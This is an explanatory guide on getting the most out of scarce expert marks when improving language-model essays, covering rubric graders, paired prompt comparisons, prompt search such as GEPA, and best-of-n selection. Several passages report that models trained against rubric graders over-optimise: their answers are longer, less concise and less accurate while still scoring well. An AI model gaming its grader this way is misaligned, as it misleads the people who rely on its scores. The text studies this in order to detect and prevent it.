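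A good grader doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with the better grader, the three strong models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less factually correct. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer.

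The expert's example rubric has the same problem, because nine tenths of its weight is on things an essay should include. A model could satisfy it with a long essay that contains several false claims. The expert could give more weight to faults, and occasionally have a grader that doesn't see the rubric compare new essays with old ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. The expert could use this sign to decide when to do her next check, though it can't detect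 a fault in the rubric itself.

*RubricArmor* (2026) lists other defences, including averaging several graders and randomly leaving out some criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. Its own method is to look for faults in the rubric and repair them before training starts.

For the criterion about objections, the expert could borrow from the dataset of critiques, since an objection in an essay is a critique of the essay's own position. Cooper and colleagues' rubric separates how central the attacked claim is from how successfully the critique attacks it. If an objection completely refutes a claim that accounts for a quarter of the argument, it refutes a quarter of the position. The rubric also settles cases that a grader could easily get wrong. Pointing out that most philosophers disagree doesn't count without an argument, and a complaint that the position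 ignores "nuanced complexities" is dead weight unless the critique says which ones.

A grader's prompt can include some rated examples along with the rubric. Cooper and colleagues gave a model their rubric and three rated critiques of a position, and its ratings of a new critique of the same position were fairly accurate. The expert could mark three essays on each question and put them in her grader's prompt. As with the judge, though, accurate ratings don't show that the grader would stay accurate when a model is trained against it.

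Rubrics seem to help most when there are few scores. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, rubrics raised agreement with the stand-in expert from 0.42 to 0.61 for an untrained grader, but only from 0.88 to 0.90 for a grader trained on 164,000 scores. Models still over-optimised against the trained grader even when it used rubrics.

The expert may therefore make the best use of her marks by writing a rubric after rereading ten of the essays, then testing it on the other 50. Fifty essays are enough to check whether the rubric works at all, but too few to choose between similar rubrics. A correlation of 0.5 measured on 50 essays has a standard error of about 0.1, which is as large as the typical differences between the grading prompts that Ye and Benton compared.

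## Using scores without changing the model

Without changing the model's weights, the philosophy expert can use her marks to decide what goes into the prompt or which of the model's essays to keep. These uses don't require a training run, so they also work with models whose weights she can't access. Some take only a few hours of marking, but a small number of marks is easy to misread.

### Comparing two prompts

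Suppose her old prompt contains only the question, and a new one adds "Raise the most serious objection to your own view, and answer it." She has the model write 30 new essays with each prompt and marks all 60, which takes ten hours. If the marks for each prompt have a standard deviation of 15.8, as in the earlier calculations, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

15.8 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 4.1 points

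A gap of less than about 8 points could therefore be chance.

The same ten hours go further if both prompts get the same 30 questions, because each question's difficulty then cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the average difference over n questions as

(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / n

Each variance here is 250. If half of the variance in true quality comes from the questions, the covariance is 112.5, and the standard error falls to √(275/30), or 3.0 points, so a gap of 6 points is enough to stand out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) found that pairing reduced the variance in nearly all of its comparisons based on human scores. But for a gap of 3 points to stand out, she would need about 120 questions, which means 240 essays and 40 hours of marking.

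Averaging several answers to each question also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining this with pairing lets researchers detect differences several times smaller. But their answers take almost no effort to score, while the expert has to read every essay. She has plenty of questions, so scoring an essay on a new question is a better use of ten minutes than scoring a second essay on an old one.

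If the 60 old essays came from the old prompt, she can reuse their marks and only has to run the new prompt on the same 60 questions. Marking the new essays takes another ten hours, but with 60 pairs the standard error is 2.1 points. As in her checks during training, she should mix in some old essays, unlabelled, to see whether her standards have shifted.

### The luckiest of many prompts

When more than two prompts are compared, the one with the highest average often owes its score to luck. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested eight prompts for sorting customers' support messages into categories. A developer who tried each prompt on 20 messages and picked the top scorer would fail to pick the best one 43% of the time. With 80 messages, a careful analysis could usually rule out the worst prompt and about two others, but couldn't identify the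 best one. Tied scores can also mislead. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 test examples right, then differed by 8 percentage points on 120 new ones.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calculates how much luck adds to the best of several scores. The best of 4 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above it. The table applies this to about 60 marks, assuming that the prompts' true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points and that all prompts get the same questions.

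| Prompts compared | Essays per prompt | Winner's apparent lead over the average prompt | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 11.7 | 2.4 |

Comparing 16 prompts instead of 4 hardly improves the choice, but it makes the winner look 7 points better. The expert can still spread her marks over many prompts, as long as she doesn't trust the winner's average. She has to mark new essays to find out how good the winner is.

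### Adding a grader to the comparison

A model can grade thousands of essays for the comparison, but its biases may favour one prompt. Arawjo recommends correcting them with a random sample of human marks:

corrected average = grader's average over all essays + average of (expert's mark − grader's mark) over the essays she marked

The expert applies this to each prompt separately. If the grader gives long essays 5 points too many and one prompt produces longer essays, the second term removes that prompt's advantage, even if she doesn't know that length caused it.

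Arawjo shows why high agreement with human markers isn't enough. He had six models grade 860 essays that students learning English had written on four topics. The models' average had what researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement with human ratings, but it showed a highly significant difference between topics that the trained raters, who had marked all the essays, did not find. A correction based on 30 human ratings per topic removed the false result.

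The correction saves the expert a modest amount of marking. If the grader's marks have a correlation of about 0.63 with hers, each set of her marks is as informative as a set about 1.5 times as large would be without the correction. Arawjo's software doesn't report results based on fewer than 15 human marks, so 60 marks are enough to compare two prompts this way, but not many more.

### Showing the model marked essays

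The expert could also put marked essays in the prompt and ask for a better one. This relies on in-context learning, in which material in the prompt changes the model's behaviour but not its weights. All 60 essays would fit in the prompt of many current models.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tried something similar using only numerical scores. After each answer, the model received a score, and its next prompt contained all its earlier answers with their scores. The answers improved as this record grew. They also improved when the model scored itself, so some of the benefit probably came from rereading and retrying rather than from an outside judge's knowledge.

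Most evidence on how well models pick up an expert's standards from a few marked examples comes from grading, where results are easy to check. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), models graded interview answers best after seeing one low-scoring, one middling and one high-scoring answer. With four or more examples, their grades drifted towards the score of the last one. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem when the examples resembled the essay being graded. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

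Extra examples soon stop helping, and long ones can make results worse. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) had models judge the reading level of texts. One example per level raised the average correlation with the correct levels from 0.60 to 0.65, and more examples did not raise it further. For the collection with the longest documents, the correlation fell with every added example, from 0.80 to 0.75.

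Models can also misread what the examples have in common. In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) put three random annotated examples in the prompts of two small models. The examples helped on a test of spotting hate speech, but on questions about public opinion, one model's score for predicting the majority view fell from 36.9 to 12.8. They also tried steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity. To compute the adjustment, they compared the activity with and without an annotator's written feedback in the prompt, using 50 samples. The score rose to 40.5, and 150 samples brought no further gain. On the harder legal tasks, steering mostly made the model raise fewer false alarms, without improving its understanding of the task.

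The philosophy expert should therefore start with three marked essays in the prompt, one weak, one middling and one good. A sentence explaining each mark would help the model tell which differences between the essays matter. She can check whether the marks themselves help by repeating the shuffling test, this time swapping the marks in the prompt.

### Searching for a better prompt

The expert can also make changes one after another, keeping those that raise the marks. A language model can propose the changes, and several methods automate the whole cycle. A well-known one is GEPA, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. It works as follows:

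1. Start with a simple prompt, and divide the tasks into one set for feedback and another for validation.
2. Pick a prompt from those found so far. A prompt normally stays in the running if it has the best score on at least one validation task, and prompts that lead on more tasks get picked more often.
3. Run it on a few feedback tasks, and collect a score and written feedback on each attempt.
4. Have a language model read the attempts, scores and feedback, and rewrite the prompt.
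5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it scores higher, test it on all the validation tasks and add it to the collection.
6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best validation average.

The second step keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success. Across four tasks, always rewriting the top-scoring prompt gained 6 points on average, while GEPA's rule gained 12.

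On six tasks, including mathematics and questions that require several searches, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 45 to 55. Reinforcement learning raised it to 49 with 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

Marking the attempts in even the smallest of these budgets would take the expert about 300 hours. But most of the attempts were used for validation, where the scores only decide which prompt to keep. GEPA learned from between 79 and 737 attempts, and it relied heavily on written feedback about them. With only a score, such as 62, the model that rewrites the prompt would have to guess what was wrong. In these experiments a program supplied the feedback, for instance by listing the requirements an answer had missed. Agrawal and colleagues note that human graders'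 explanations could be used instead.

Prompt search may also have little to find, as in Ye and Benton's story experiment, where better prompts gained nothing.

### Revising the text itself

The same kind of search can improve a single essay. In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a model writes a first version and then a revision. A judge says which is better and why. The winner is then compared with the next revision, and the judge's comments are added to a record, whichever version won. The model reads the whole record before each new revision.

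Lee and colleagues used this method to improve drawings over five rounds, with a model as the judge. The resulting drawings nearly always matched or beat those by a model that had read the judge's full criteria but got no comments. They also ran the method for 1,000 steps to design molecules that should bind to a given protein, and used a simulation to score the molecules. According to Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, the method needed 3.8 times fewer simulations than reinforcement learning.

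The molecule experiments also measured how much the comments mattered.

| What the model received | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| Which version was better, with comments | 9.91 |
| Only which version was better | 8.17 |
| Nothing (independent attempts, best one kept) | 8.13 |
| Comments that belonged to other molecules | 7.81 |

Knowing only which version was better helped barely more than making independent attempts and keeping the best. The comparison favors comments, because they included chemical measurements and facts about known drugs that the score didn't contain.

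*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports that, on a logic task, choosing among five rewritten prompts at each step beat accepting every rewrite, while checking a single rewrite before accepting it made no significant difference. In that setting, the gains came mostly from having more chances to find a good prompt. If this is common, comments may matter less than the number of tries, and an expert who can try only a few prompts should expect smaller gains than in these experiments.

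### When every score is expensive

In *MDForge*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had even fewer scores than the philosophy expert. Their system writes programs that simulate how strongly small molecules bind to a larger one. Testing a program on one molecule takes about two hours on a graphics processor, and each trial used four molecules. The search stopped after five successful trials, so the system learned from about 20 simulations, not counting failed ones.

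They made up for this by getting more information from each trial. After each of its four stages, the program reports measurements such as whether the simulation has settled. Three language models with different specialities then discuss the measurements and write a critique that identifies the faulty part, and another model revises the program.

Wang and colleagues tested the programs on new molecules by comparing the predicted order of binding strength with the measured one. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is exactly right, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. For one of the three larger molecules, the final program reached 0.56, compared with 0.24 when the system received only a summary of each trial's outcome. Removing the discussion lowered the result to 0.33, and removing the stage measurements lowered it to 0.16. A standard program written by human experts reached 0.68.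 These tests used only ten new molecules. For another of the larger molecules, tested with five, the method did no better than the simpler one.

The expert could copy this by asking the model for an outline before each essay, then for the main objection, and commenting on each part. A realistic search might take five rounds. In each, she comments on ten essays and has a model revise the prompt. At 20 minutes per essay, this takes about 17 hours. She shouldn't reject a revision just because its ten essays averaged a few points less, since the difference between two prompts on ten shared questions has a standard error of about 5 points. The marks can only catch large failures, so she has to rely on the comments to guide the search.

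### Using the same marks twice

The scores that guide a search can overstate how well its result works, and Hu and Tang measured by how much. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for several tasks, keeping any version that scored higher and reusing the same test items each time. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new items when the search used 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. After the first rewrite, most of the proposed changes were harmful, so many apparent improvements were luck.

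GEPA has the same problem. With 16 validation items, its score for classifying questions rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. Its score for sorting bank customers' requests rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was about 1. More validation items made the measured gains much more accurate but didn't improve GEPA's prompts. In the simpler loops, more items improved the final instructions on one task but not on another.

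*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) shows that an apparent gain may not carry over to new problems. SkillOpt, a method that edits a page of instructions, improved a model's score on 50 mathematics problems by 6 points after 20 checks, but the gain on new problems was only 0.4 points. GEPA also raised the score by 6 points, on 100 problems with only three candidates, and the model's accuracy on new problems rose from 85% to 91%. The researchers also simulated searches in which no candidate was really better. By luck alone, the top scorer of 20 candidates on 50 problems typically led by about 6 points, and the top scorer of three on 100 problems by about 2.

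A revised prompt can also fit the questions used to revise it too closely. One prompt that GEPA wrote for finding documents includes advice on looking up the population of the Madeira archipelago, presumably because of a training question. The expert's revised prompt might tell the model to discuss whether the dead can be disappointed, which would help an essay about the promise but spoil one on the logic of necessity.

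The remedy is to test the original and final prompts on questions that played no part in the search. Hu and Tang did this with 64 new items, which removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The expert could set aside 30 questions before she starts. Marking both prompts' essays on them takes ten hours, which brings the whole search to about 27 hours. If she dislikes the result and keeps revising, she needs new questions for the next test.

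### Keeping the best of several essays

An expert who needs only an occasional good essay can skip the search. In best-of-n, the model writes n essays on the question, and the expert or a grader picks the best. Earlier, she did this to collect training examples, but she can also use the essay she picks. The table shows the expected gain over the model's average essay on the same question, using the same assumptions as before. The grader's marks correlate at 0.5 with true quality.

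| Essays written | Gain if the expert picks | Gain if the grader picks | Expert's marking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 40 minutes |
| 16 | 17 | 9 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

A gain of ten points from 40 minutes of reading is more than she could expect from most changes to the prompt. But the gains shrink quickly as she reads more essays. The winning mark would also again overstate the chosen essay's quality, by about 4 points on average with 16 essays.

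Best-of-n still can't supply a serious objection if none of the essays has one. Using a grader also adds a risk of over-optimisation, because the more essays it chooses from, the more likely it is to find one it overrates. The grader could narrow 16 essays down to four for the expert to read, which keeps her time at 40 minutes and gives her a chance to catch its mistakes.

Unlike a better prompt, best-of-n requires her to score new essays for every question. Choosing among four essays on each of 100 questions would take her about 67 hours, more than twice as long as the prompt search and its final test combined.
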